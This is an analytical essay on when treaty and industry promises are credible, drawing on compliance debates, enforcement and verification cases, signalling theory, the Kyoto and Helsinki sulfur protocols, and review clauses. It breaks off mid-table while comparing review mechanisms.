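The games also show that people may break even precise promises. When only the threshold was uncertain, students pledged an average of almost 16 chips each, or about 158 per group. They delivered 77 per group, and 82 percent of them gave less than they had pledged, even though the pledges were exact numbers and everyone could see who had broken them. When the threshold was known, 98 percent gave at least what they had pledged.

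### When is vagueness reasonable?

Setting a precise target early can commit governments to the wrong number. A year after the Copenhagen Accord, governments were already discussing whether to replace its 2°C goal with 1.5°C. Some conservation scientists argue that the area figures in Aichi Target 11 were too low to halt species loss. A number written into an agreement may also be hard to change, because governments that find it convenient can defend it as settled.

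A broad standard can work better than a precise one if someone has the power to decide what it covers. When the founders of the European Economic Community wrote its competition rules in the 1950s, they explicitly banned price-fixing. Because they could not foresee every scheme, they also banned agreements that distort competition and left the courts to decide which ones did. Court decisions and further regulations gradually produced a detailed body of law. A reluctant government may even prefer precision in such cases. During the 1998 talks on an international criminal court, the United States pressed for exact definitions of each offense because it wanted to limit the court's authority.

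Firm wording can also deter countries from making pledges. Bodansky argues that far fewer countries would probably have made pledges at Copenhagen if the pledges had been legally binding, and that others might have promised less. His argument is mainly about legal obligation, but a government that fears being found in breach has similar reasons to avoid a precise target.

A vague target reflects ordinary caution when the right number is still unknown and the parties have assigned someone to set it by a certain date. The parties may also settle the details themselves, as governments did when they agreed precise rules two years after the loosely worded 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. But nobody can be sure at adoption that such rules will follow, so a deadline for writing them is better evidence of commitment than a general intention to write them.

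A vague target is a warning sign when the promiser could easily have been precise and will also judge its own success. A government that publishes its emissions every year has no technical reason to promise only "meaningful reductions". The suspicion is stronger if that government writes exact figures into the parts of the agreement that benefit it, such as the money it will receive.

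## How much do enforcement and verification matter?

When a target is precise, outsiders can tell whether a government has met it, but only if somebody checks. Even then, a government that expects no consequences may not mind the result. Verification (outside checks) is therefore separate from enforcement (consequences for breaking a promise), and an instrument can have both, neither or only one.

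Oil tankers used to rinse their tanks at sea and pump the oily water overboard. An international convention limited these discharges from 1954, and governments could fine ships that broke the limits, but hardly anyone measured discharges at sea. They ran at three to thirty times the legal limit, according to *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996). In 1978 governments switched to an equipment rule that required tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks so that it never mixed with oil. Inspectors could check this in port and detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The new tanks were expensive and left less room for cargo, but compliance became almost perfect.

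| | Penalties | No set penalties |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside checks** | Tanker equipment rules (1978): port inspectors can detain a ship | INF Treaty (1987): American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites |
| **Few or no outside checks** | Tanker discharge limits (1954): fines, but little monitoring at sea | Biological Weapons Convention (1972): no inspectors |

Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped a whole class of nuclear missiles while inspectors from the other side watched. The treaty set no penalty for cheating, although either side could withdraw. The new system for tankers made cheating both easy to spot and expensive, so we can't tell from that case alone which change mattered more.

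### Do states comply because treaties require little?

Most treaties have no serious penalties, yet governments seem to keep most of their promises. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that this is to be expected. Officials don't have time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every obligation, so following the rules becomes routine, and anyone who proposes breaking one has to persuade the rest of the bureaucracy. Governments also help write the treaties they sign, and sometimes discover their interests during the talks.

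Chayes and Chayes think that when a state fails to comply with a treaty, it usually has not chosen to cheat. The treaty may be ambiguous, the state may lack the money or skilled staff to carry it out, or economic and social conditions may have changed. They therefore favor clearer rules, technical help, better ways of settling disputes and more openness about what each party is doing. They consider sanctions costly, hard to organize and of doubtful use.

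Chayes and Chayes treat states' tendency to comply as a useful working assumption, and they acknowledge that nobody can measure how often states comply in general. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but not Turkey or Jordan, and it isn't obvious how to weigh the neighbors it left alone against those it attacked.

Downs and colleagues accept that compliance with treaties is high but argue that this doesn't show penalties are unnecessary. They imagine a school board member who checks whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the district's orchestras. She counts wrong notes at fifteen concerts, finds no more than in a district that kept its rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks the possibility that the under-rehearsed orchestras switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose which treaties to sign, and may avoid those they would be tempted to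 break. High compliance would then show only that most treaties require little more than their members would have done anyway.

Chayes and Chayes give the example of the international whaling convention. Its members kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

Downs and colleagues also doubt that most violations are innocent. The Washington Naval Treaty, agreed after the First World War, allowed navies to convert certain warships into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. Two American carriers were close to 36,000 tons, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. The treaty's tonnage limits were clear, though other parts of it were ambiguous. Members of international fisheries commissions often broke catch limits too, and the main offenders included rich countries that could have afforded to monitor their own boats.

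Downs and colleagues have the better argument about what high compliance proves. Their evidence that stronger penalties would produce more ambitious treaties is weaker, partly because strongly enforced treaties are rare. The INF Treaty and the cuts in long-range nuclear weapons that followed it were ambitious and had no set penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing then, which makes it hard to say what the treaties changed. They also concede that new technology, prices, ideas and changes of government have done more for cooperation than all enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

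### Why deeper cuts need stronger penalties

Suppose two countries pollute the same lake, and each has already made the cuts whose benefits at home cover their cost. The first extra unit of cuts would cost each country 1, the second 3 and the third 5. Every extra unit is worth 6 to the other country. The countries consider a treaty under which both cut by the same amount.

| Extra cuts by each country | Yearly gain to each if both comply | Yearly gain to a cheat if the other complies | Penalty needed |
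|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 5 | 6 | More than 1 |
| 2 units | 8 | 12 | More than 4 |
| 3 units | 9 | 18 | More than 9 |

The best treaty has each country cut three units, since a fourth would cost 7 and bring a benefit of only 6. But moving from one unit to three raises the benefit of the treaty from 5 to 9, while the temptation to cheat rises from 1 to 9. If the countries can agree only on a penalty of 2, they can sustain a cut of at most one unit each. An observer would then see perfect compliance and a very weak penalty, and might wrongly conclude that a stronger penalty would make no difference.

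Downs and colleagues find the same pattern in a model of trade. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and punish cheating by suspending their agreement. Suspending it for two periods is enough to protect a 5 percent tariff cut, but even permanent suspension cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 percent.

Verification matters because a penalty deters only people who expect to be caught. If inspectors catch one cheat in three, the penalty for breaking the three-unit treaty has to exceed 27 instead of 9. Quick detection can also replace some of the penalty. If the neighbor notices at once and stops its own cuts, the cheat never receives the 18. Chayes and Chayes rely on something like this when they argue that the likelihood of discovery can deter violations without any sanction. Quick detection works less well where retaliation would hurt everyone, as it would if countries answered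 a broken climate pledge by emitting more.

Trade rules developed roughly as Downs and colleagues would predict. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main postwar trade agreement, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members authorized retaliation only once. In the 1990s governments agreed on much more demanding rules, created the World Trade Organization (WTO), and abolished the veto, so that a ruling would stand unless every member rejected it. This shows that governments thought demanding rules needed stronger enforcement, though they may have regretted it later. The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body until, in December 2019, it had too few members to hear new cases. A losing country could then stall a ruling by appealing.

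### What 224 studies of treaties found

In 2022, Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the largest test so far of whether treaties work, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They collected 224 quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries, converted the results to a common scale and combined the results of the 82 better studies. Summarizing the findings in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman write that treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their intended effects, while treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall.

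The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results. Studies linked it to worse human rights practices and more child labor, but linked GATT, a trade agreement, to less child labor. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that little will happen if they ignore them. If so, they are using these treaties much as Gardiner's leaders use a shadow solution.

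The researchers then looked at four design features of the treaties outside trade and finance: enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, and procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency. Only enforcement was associated with better results. Taken at face value, this supports Downs and colleagues over Chayes and Chayes, who emphasized transparency.

Outside trade and finance, however, the finding on enforcement rests on only two treaties. Yun reports in *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds* that two of the five environmental treaties in the review had enforcement mechanisms, and none of the 28 treaties on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did. Penalties may not be the only thing that sets those two apart, and a large number of studies doesn't solve this if they all cover the same two treaties.

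Trade and finance treaties do not settle whether enforcement matters either. Nine of the 20 in the review had enforcement mechanisms, but a co-author of the review says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that these treaties worked with or without them. One likely reason is that trade concessions are reciprocal. An exporter shut out of a foreign market complains to its own government, which can withdraw a concession in return even when the treaty provides no formal penalty. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* contrasts trade with human rights, where a government has no comparable stake in how another treats its own citizens.

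Two other results suggest that penalties are only part of the explanation. Treaties negotiated among fewer countries tended to have larger effects, perhaps because negotiators had to weaken them less. Studies also found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing rather than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman take this as a sign that the negotiations themselves may change how governments behave, a view close to that of Chayes and Chayes.

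The review also shows a weakness of using missing enforcement as an indicator. Of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance, 31 had no enforcement mechanism, and a feature that nearly every instrument has does little to distinguish shadow solutions from genuine commitments. Suppose, for illustration, that all 50 shadow solutions and 44 of the 50 genuine commitments in a set of 100 instruments lack penalties. Finding no penalties in a new instrument would raise the probability that it is a shadow solution from 50 to only 53 percent. Finding penalties would be much more informative, because in this example only genuine commitments have them.

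### The chemical industry regulates itself

Companies face a similar problem when they promise to restrain themselves. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. The American industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a program in which members promised to follow shared codes on health, safety and the environment.

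Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, explains why such a program is vulnerable. One company's failure often harms the whole industry, so every company gains if all of them behave well. But each would prefer to let the others bear the cost. Companies with poor records also have a strong reason to join, because membership may make them look better than they are, and they may reduce their efforts once they have joined.

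Supporters of self-regulation expected peer pressure and shared norms to overcome these temptations, while critics expected companies to take advantage of any program without explicit sanctions. Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested both predictions on Responsible Care in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Their results favored the critics, and they concluded that opportunism can overcome the pressure to conform even in a powerful industry association, and that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

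Lenox said in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the chemical industry as a whole had been cleaning up, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. A simple comparison of members' pollution over time would therefore have made Responsible Care look better, but it could not show that the program caused the decline. Crediting the program would require showing that members improved more than similar companies that had not joined.

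The industry responded to the study by saying that it had already replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification. The association later also required outside auditors to certify members' management systems. King writes in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox helped the program improve. He also says that successful programs often use outside checks, backed by pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation.

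Certification makes it harder for a company to claim that it follows the codes while ignoring them. It is weaker evidence about pollution, because an auditor can confirm that a plant has good procedures and complete records without measuring its emissions. A certificate is better evidence when the auditor checks the outcome the public cares about and a company that fails loses something it values.

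### Two bans on weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention both ban an entire class of weapons, but only the chemical convention has inspectors. Under the biological convention, which opened for signature in 1972, a country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no inspectors had the right to investigate. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

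The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 with a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Countries have to declare their stockpiles, and inspectors verify the destruction. By July 2023 they had confirmed that every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes in total, had been destroyed. No comparable body exists to verify whether any country has given up its biological weapons.

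Inspections were much less useful against undeclared weapons. The OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Less than six months later, attackers in England poisoned a former Russian spy with Novichok, a nerve agent. In July 2026, Britain sanctioned seven Russian scientists and two laboratories, accusing them of helping to develop Novichok and the chemical believed to have killed the opposition activist Alexei Navalny in 2024 (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks*, 2026). Britain imposed this penalty based on its own conclusions, years after the first attack.

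Inspectors could also achieve less in biology than the contrast between the conventions suggests. Factories can use the same equipment to make vaccines and weapons, and a laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of a pathogen from a tiny sample. The United States gave these difficulties as one reason for rejecting a draft verification agreement in 2001. It also feared that inspectors would expose military and commercial secrets. A lack of verification is therefore less suspicious when nobody knows how to verify compliance reliably, provided governments keep trying to find out.

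Governments have made slow progress with that work. In 2022 they created a working group to strengthen the biological convention, with a mandate that includes "possible legally-binding measures" (United Nations, 2026). They encouraged the group to finish by the end of 2025 if possible (CBW Events, 2025), but it was still negotiating in August 2026. By then delegates had agreed at least informally on 93.5 percent of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), and had formally settled almost all the sub-paragraphs on verification. But those sub-paragraphs describe what future discussions of verification might cover and do not create a verification system.

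The group has five working days in December 2026 to settle the rest before its mandate ends, and governments will hold their next review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about an agreement but warned that without one "the whole process risks imploding". Even an agreement would leave the convention without inspectors for now. The figure of 93.5 percent alone would give a very different impression.

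### Canada leaves Kyoto

On paper, the Kyoto Protocol had both verification and a penalty. Expert teams reviewed each country's emissions figures. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30 percent in the next commitment period, and lost the right to sell emission permits in the meantime.

Canada had promised to bring its average emissions for 2008–2012 down to 6 percent below the 1990 level, but in 2009 its emissions were about 17 percent above that level. If the 1990 level is set at 100, Canada had promised 94 and was emitting 117. At that rate it would have missed its target by 23 points a year. With the extra 30 percent, it would have owed further cuts of about 30 points a year in the next period.

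In December 2011 Canada's environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that the country would withdraw from the Kyoto Protocol. He said that staying would mean buying about $14 billion worth of permits from abroad. Kyoto allowed any party to leave with one year's notice, so Canada was out by December 2012, before anyone could formally find that it had missed its target. Canada had also refused to take on a target for the next period, so the penalty for missing the first one had nothing to apply to.

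Everyone could see that Canada was missing its target, so the failure was in enforcement rather than verification. A penalty has little force if a country can escape it by giving a year's notice, so anyone assessing an instrument should read its withdrawal clause alongside its penalties. The ozone treaty puts more pressure on countries that stay outside it by restricting trade with them. Assessing fines under AI laws similarly means asking whether a company can avoid them by moving or withholding a product, and whether it would lose more by doing so than by paying.

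Yet Canada's exit may also show that the target had some force. A government that expected no consequences could have stayed in, missed the target and apologized. Canada lost some goodwill by leaving openly, but it made its position clear to everyone else.

### Can courts and voters enforce a promise?

Even when a treaty has no penalties, a government that breaks its word can face consequences at home. Citizens may vote against it, campaigners may embarrass it, and judges may order it to act. Koremenos (2014) therefore warns against assuming that an agreement without formal inducements to comply is meaningless. She cites Beth Simmons, who found that human rights treaties without enforcement mechanisms can help bring about enforcement elsewhere.

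In a case brought by the environmental group Urgenda, the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the government in 2019 to cut emissions to at least 25 percent below 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The judges based the order largely on the European Convention on Human Rights, since no climate treaty imposed that target on the Netherlands alone. The country narrowly met the target, partly because the pandemic reduced emissions.

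Canadian campaigners had less success. In 2007 opposition parties passed a law that required the government to meet the Kyoto target. The government admitted in its published plan that it would not do so. An environmental group sued, but the Federal Court ruled in 2008 that these were political matters for Parliament. Parliament repealed the law in 2012. A law that seems to make a promise enforceable therefore depends on judges being willing to apply it.

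Domestic politics can also work against a promise. *International institutions mobilize* (2013), a commentary on a working paper by the political scientist Stephen Chaudoin, points out that people who stand to lose from compliance matter as well as those who support it. A climate treaty may encourage wind companies to lobby for it, but it also gives coal companies a reason to lobby harder against it. The people who would benefit most from action on a distant risk may be children or not yet born, and so unable to vote. When a promise concerns such a risk, an analyst should look for a specific group with both the legal right and a strong reason to hold the government to its word.

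### Which governments accept penalties?

Governments choose which treaties to sign, which complicates any comparison between treaties with and without penalties. *Experimentally Testing the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties* describes this as perhaps the greatest obstacle to measuring treaties' effects, because nobody assigns commitments to states at random. If only governments that already intend to comply accept penalties, treaties with penalties will perform better even if the penalties change nothing.

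Under Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, countries promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. Political scientists disagree about how much this promise constrains them. Simmons found in 2000 that countries that accepted the obligation were more likely to keep payments free. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that most of this difference reflected which countries had signed up. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Simmons and Daniel Hopkins accepted that selection was a problem, but they disputed von Stein's method and argued that a treaty can both screen out unwilling countries and constrain its members.

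This objection weakens claims about what penalties cause more than it weakens their use as an indicator. If sincere governments accept strong penalties and insincere ones refuse them, penalties help to tell the two apart even if nobody ever imposes one. But a government's acceptance of a severe penalty is misleading when the promise is very easy to keep.

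## When does a promise cost enough to be believed?

A government that doesn't intend to keep a promise can sign the same text and give the same speeches as one that does. To tell them apart, an outsider has to find something that the insincere government would be unwilling to copy. Economists first worked out what this requires by studying job applications.

An employer usually can't tell how productive applicants are until after hiring them, and every applicant has a reason to claim to be excellent. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows how education can help employers tell applicants apart even if it teaches nothing useful. In its example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and the same education costs the less productive workers twice as much in money and effort combined. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached a certain level of education and 1 to everyone else,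 so reaching that level is worth 1 to either kind of worker. If it costs the less productive workers 1.5 and the more productive ones 0.75, only the more productive ones will reach it. Everyone would reach an easier level that cost them 0.8 and 0.4, and no one would reach a harder level that cost 2.4 and 1.2.

The same reasoning applies to promises. Let B be the benefit of being believed, and c the cost of an act that is supposed to show sincerity. The act separates the sincere from the insincere only if:

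c(sincere) ≤ B < c(insincere)

The table uses invented costs and sets B at 10.

| Act | Cost to a sincere party | Cost to an insincere party | Who does it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing a declaration | 1 | 1 | Both |
| Paying a large fee | 12 | 12 | Neither |
| Posting a bond that the promiser loses by breaking the promise | 4 | 15 | Only the sincere party |

A bond costs a sincere party something because it ties up money and could be lost through bad luck, while an insincere party expects to lose all of it. Credibility depends on the difference between these costs, so a promise can be convincing without hurting the people who mean it.

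A signature that costs everyone 1 is not evidence of good or bad faith, because sincere and insincere parties both sign. It is stronger evidence of bad faith when a government could have posted the bond and chose not to. But some sincere governments are poor, and if the bond would cost one of them 12, its refusal would wrongly suggest bad faith.

The benefit of being believed can also change. If a disaster frightens the public and B rises to 20, an insincere party will pay 15 for the bond, so the bond no longer distinguishes sincere parties from insincere ones. Promises made in the weeks after an accident therefore need stronger backing than the same promises made in a quiet year.

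### When is talk enough?

Game theorists use "cheap talk" for statements that cost nothing in themselves. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue that such statements can still be informative, depending on what the speaker wants the listener to think. In their example, a company has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and an applicant, Sally, knows her own ability. If Sally would be unhappy in a job that didn't match her ability, she has no reason to lie and the company can simply ask her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better, the company learns nothing from her answer.

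Sally might also want to exaggerate only a little. The company can't trust an exact claim, because she would always add a few points, but it may be able to trust a rough one. If the only choices are "average" and "excellent", an average Sally who claims to be excellent could end up in a job she can't handle. Listeners can therefore sometimes learn more from a vague statement than from a precise one.

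A government that promises to cut emissions usually gains if other countries believe it and cut more, whatever it plans to do itself. But incentives can also favor honesty. In Barrett and Dannenberg's laboratory games, pledges never cost anything to make, yet students mostly kept them when they knew the threshold their group had to reach, because each of them gained by helping to reach it. When they didn't know the threshold, they mostly broke their pledges.

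### Four ways to pay

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make their words costly. They can sink costs by spending money at the outset, for example by mobilizing troops, or they can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they back down, as when a president makes a public vow that voters will remember.

Costly signals differ in when the leader bears the cost and whether it depends on what the leader does next. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two missing combinations. Installment costs come later and are due whether or not the leader follows through, such as the upkeep of a military base abroad. Reducible costs come first, but the leader recovers part of them by following through. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, for instance, President Kennedy evacuated military families from the American base at Guantánamo, which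 would have made a war less costly for the United States.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies the four types to AI.

| Type | When does the promiser pay? | Does keeping the promise reduce the cost? | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | At the start | No | Building facilities to test AI systems |
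| Reducible costs | At the start | Yes | Investing in models that people can interpret more easily |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes | Public commitments to test models |

A cost of any type can be too small to make a promise believable. A public commitment to test a model ties a company's hands only if somebody would punish the company for skipping the tests. Installment costs are also weaker because a later government can stop paying them. If a parliament promises an inspectorate ten years of funding and pays for the first year, it has sunk only that year's money and could still cancel the other nine.

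Reducible costs, which are paid up front and pay off only if the promise is kept, are particularly useful against dangers that take decades to arrive. For example, a government might build power lines to windy regions before closing its coal plants. This wastes money if the wind farms never follow, but a government that intends to build them is only paying early for lines it needs anyway.

In experiments with 1,707 American adults, Quek tested how convincing people find each type. Participants read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

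| Type of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost was no more convincing than none, except when X could recover it by carrying out the threat. One reason, Fearon had suggested, is that a half-hearted signal may show that the sender wasn't determined enough to send a bigger one. That would count against token gestures such as a very small contribution to a very large fund.

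But the ratings in the first column differ by up to 1.34 points, even though all four threats were free. That difference is larger than the effect of a high cost for every type except reducible costs, so the wording of the scenarios evidently mattered a great deal. The experiments also measured what people believe about threats of war, which may differ from what they should believe about promises to reduce a risk. In earlier games, Quek found that players the experimenter had made more resolved were more likely to sink costs, but their opponents gave way equally often with or without the signal. An outsider can therefore learn something from a costly act even when most of the audience ignores it.

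### Thirty percent less sulfur

The cost that matters in judging a promise is the cost of what it adds to existing plans, not the total cost of the action. If a government was already going to spend a billion dollars on cleaner power stations, promising to do so costs it nothing extra. An insincere government with the same plans could make the promise just as easily.

Europe's first treaty limit on sulfur dioxide shows how hard it can be to tell what a promise added. In the 1960s scientists began to link sulfur emissions from continental Europe to acid lakes in Scandinavia. Several governments doubted the link until studies in the 1970s confirmed it. In 1979 countries in Europe and North America adopted a convention on cross-border air pollution, but it only required them to "endeavour to limit" such pollution and reduce it as far as possible. In 1984 they agreed how to pay for a joint program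 to monitor emissions and track where the pollution landed.

The Helsinki Protocol followed in July 1985. Countries that ratified it had to cut their sulfur emissions, or the amount crossing their borders, by at least 30 percent from 1980 levels by 1993. This promise had a numerical target, a base year, a deadline only eight years away and a monitoring program, so it would have scored well on most of the usual indicators.

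The base year is the weak point because governments signed in 1985 but counted their cuts from 1980, so each could claim credit for any cuts it had made in the previous five years. Some had been cutting sulfur for reasons of their own. France, for example, was replacing oil and coal with nuclear power. *Voluntary Cutbacks and Pretreaty Behavior* (Murdoch and Sandler, 1997) models the demand for cuts in those five years as the choices of governments that were not cooperating with one another.

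Suppose a signatory's emissions were 100 in 1980 and 75 in 1985, and existing plans would bring them to 72 by 1993. A target of 70 would be a 30% cut from the 1980 level, but would require a reduction of only 2 units beyond existing plans.

Added effort = (expected level without the promise − target) / expected level without the promise

The result is (72 − 70) / 72, or about 3 percent, although the government can truthfully announce a cut of 30 percent. Anyone can do this calculation on the day of signing if there is a decent forecast of what would happen without the promise. A forecast made before the negotiations is best, because nobody gains much by inflating it then.

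Two early assessments, by Marc Levy in 1993 and in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* in 2000, concluded that the protocol had cut emissions more than countries would have without it. Murdoch, Sandler and Sargent (1997), in *A Tale of Two Collectives*, found that their model of 25 European countries explained the sulfur cuts well. Later researchers have cited that paper both for and against the treaty. Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, points out that the paper covered only countries within the agreement and so can't show what would have happened without the agreement.

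*Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (Ringquist and Kostadinova, 2005) reported the most damaging finding about the protocol. The study compared 19 European countries from 1980 to 1994 and took into account that countries had chosen whether to join. Those that ratified cut their emissions significantly, but the protocol itself had no discernible effect.

### How do analysts estimate what would have happened?

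The simplest way to estimate a treaty's effect is to compare countries that ratify it with those that don't. If emissions fall by 30 percent in the first group and 10 percent in the second, this method attributes the difference of 20 percentage points to the treaty. It assumes that emissions in both groups would have changed by the same percentage without the treaty. That assumption is often wrong, because countries whose emissions are already falling have the most reason to sign a promise to cut them.

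Some researchers deal with this by letting each country have its own underlying trend and crediting the treaty only with departures from that trend. But a treaty that works gradually can look like part of the trend. In 2011, Aakvik and Tjøtta found no significant effect of the Helsinki Protocol. Isaksen later reran their analysis and found that the country trends were the main reason for that result.

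Isaksen instead built a "synthetic" twin for each country that ratified. The twin is a weighted mix of countries that did not ratify, and the weights are chosen so that the twin matches the real country's emissions and other characteristics before the treaty. If a twin is 60 percent Country A, whose emissions fall from 100 to 95, and 40 percent Country B, whose emissions fall from 100 to 80, the twin's emissions fall to 89. If the real country's emissions fall to 68, they are 21 points below the twin's. To check that such gaps did not arise by chance, Isaksen also calculated them for countries that never ratified.

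With 1980 as the starting point, emissions in the countries that ratified were 23 percent below their twins' after five years and 22 percent below after ten. This result was highly statistically significant and contradicted most earlier studies. When the starting point was 1987, the year the protocol took effect, the difference was small and not statistically significant.

The whole gap therefore opened between 1980 and 1985, before anyone had signed the protocol. Isaksen argues that governments were responding early, since the 1979 convention was aimed at sulfur and a 1980 base year would have rewarded quick cuts if governments knew of it in advance. She acknowledges that countries with falling emissions may instead have been more inclined to ratify. Her twins match the real countries' past, so they can't fully rule this out. A country that opened a series of nuclear power stations in the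 early 1980s for reasons unrelated to acid rain would also see its emissions fall below its twin's.

There is fairly good evidence that signing the Helsinki Protocol in 1985 required little of governments, because on either interpretation little extra happened afterward. The evidence that European cooperation on sulfur achieved nothing is much weaker. If Isaksen is right, the negotiations and the shared science changed what governments did, and the protocol mostly recorded the results. An analyst who judged only the final text would miss that. The targets in Helsinki's replacement, the 1994 Oslo Protocol, do not look much more demanding. A 2003 study by Finus and Tjøtta, which Isaksen reviews, found that they were very close to what governments would have chosen in their own interests.

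A promise to do what is already planned may still have some value as insurance, for example if coal becomes cheaper. That value is hard to see in the data because it appears only when plans change. It is similarly hard to tell which cuts under the ozone treaty companies would have made anyway.

### Kyoto's surplus

Russia had to do even less to keep its promise under the Kyoto Protocol. It agreed to keep its average emissions for 2008–2012 at or below the 1990 level, but the collapse of Soviet industry had already reduced them by about a third. Russia could have let its emissions grow by nearly half and still complied. Kyoto also let countries sell their unused allowances.

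If Russia's 1990 level is set at 100 and its emissions stayed at 65, it could sell 35 units each year without doing anything, so its promise had a negative cost. Critics called these surplus units "hot air". Buyers could use them instead of cutting their own emissions, so a promise that led to no extra cuts in Russia could reduce cuts elsewhere. Gardiner observes that once the United States had withdrawn, much of the action left in Kyoto was bound to happen anyway.

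### Can an empty promise become useful?

Human rights treaties are an extreme case of promises that are easy to make, since a repressive government can ratify one and expect little trouble for ignoring it. In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), the political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton and the sociologist Kiyoteru Tsutsui compared treaty ratification with records of government repression from 1976 to 1999. They found that governments often ratified treaties for show, and that ratification alone did little to improve their conduct and sometimes coincided with worse abuses.

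Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui argue that even insincere promises can be useful, and call their finding a "paradox of empty promises". They found that governments treated people better in countries with stronger links to international civil society, measured by citizens' membership in international organizations. They argue that by ratifying human rights treaties in such numbers, even insincere governments helped make human rights a standard that campaigners could use against them.

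The Soviet Union gave its critics this kind of opening in 1975, when it signed the Helsinki Final Act, a nonbinding East–West agreement with passages on human rights. The next year, dissidents in Moscow formed a group to monitor whether their government was keeping its word. The authorities jailed many members, and the group disbanded in 1982, but by then similar groups had formed in other countries and Western governments were raising their cases.

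The statistical evidence for the campaigners' influence has the same weakness as the evidence on sulfur. Governments that let citizens join foreign organizations may have been growing less repressive for other reasons. The mechanism also depends on people campaigning, which future generations can't do.

Even where campaigners can hold a government to its promise, the signature is not evidence that the government was sincere. A government might sign for a benefit of 10 when signing seems to cost only 1, but the cost may rise to 12 if campaigners make broken promises embarrassing enough. An insincere government that foresaw this would not have signed, so campaigners can trap only those insincere governments that underestimate the eventual cost.

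## When does a review change what parties must do?

Defenders of a weak promise often say that it will get stronger later. Many instruments include a review clause, under which the parties meet every few years to assess their progress. The clause makes a weak text look provisional, because ministers can point to the next review when critics say the targets are too low.

Negotiators at Paris in 2015 planned to start modestly and tighten later. The climate scientist Jim Hansen, whom Gardiner quotes, mocked the idea of setting a target "and then try to do a little better every five years". Surya Sethi, a former Indian negotiator, complained that the deal had put off the hard choices for at least eight years, until the first review in 2023. But this approach is sensible if the tightening happens. That depends on whether the review is binding, meaning that its findings can change what a party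 must do.

### Five parts to look for

Anyone can check a review clause for five things on the day of signing:

- a fixed date or trigger that the parties can't easily postpone
- a reviewer who is independent of the parties
- findings about each party by name, as well as about the group
- a duty to respond to those findings by a deadline
- a default that applies if nobody acts

Whether a review changes what parties must do depends partly on the default, the rule that applies if they can't agree, which is easy to overlook. Suppose ten countries cap a pollutant at 100 units and agree to review the cap in five years. Scientists then find that the safe level is 80. If the cap stays at 100 unless all ten countries agree to lower it, one reluctant country can keep it there by refusing. If the cap falls to 70 unless all ten agree on something else, that country has to negotiate to avoid 70, which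 gives it a reason to accept 80.

A review can also loosen an obligation, as may happen when a company revises its own safety framework, so the direction of the default matters too. Once an instrument has been through a review or two, another test is whether any review has changed an obligation.

| | Paris global stocktake | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty conferences | UK Climate Change Committee |
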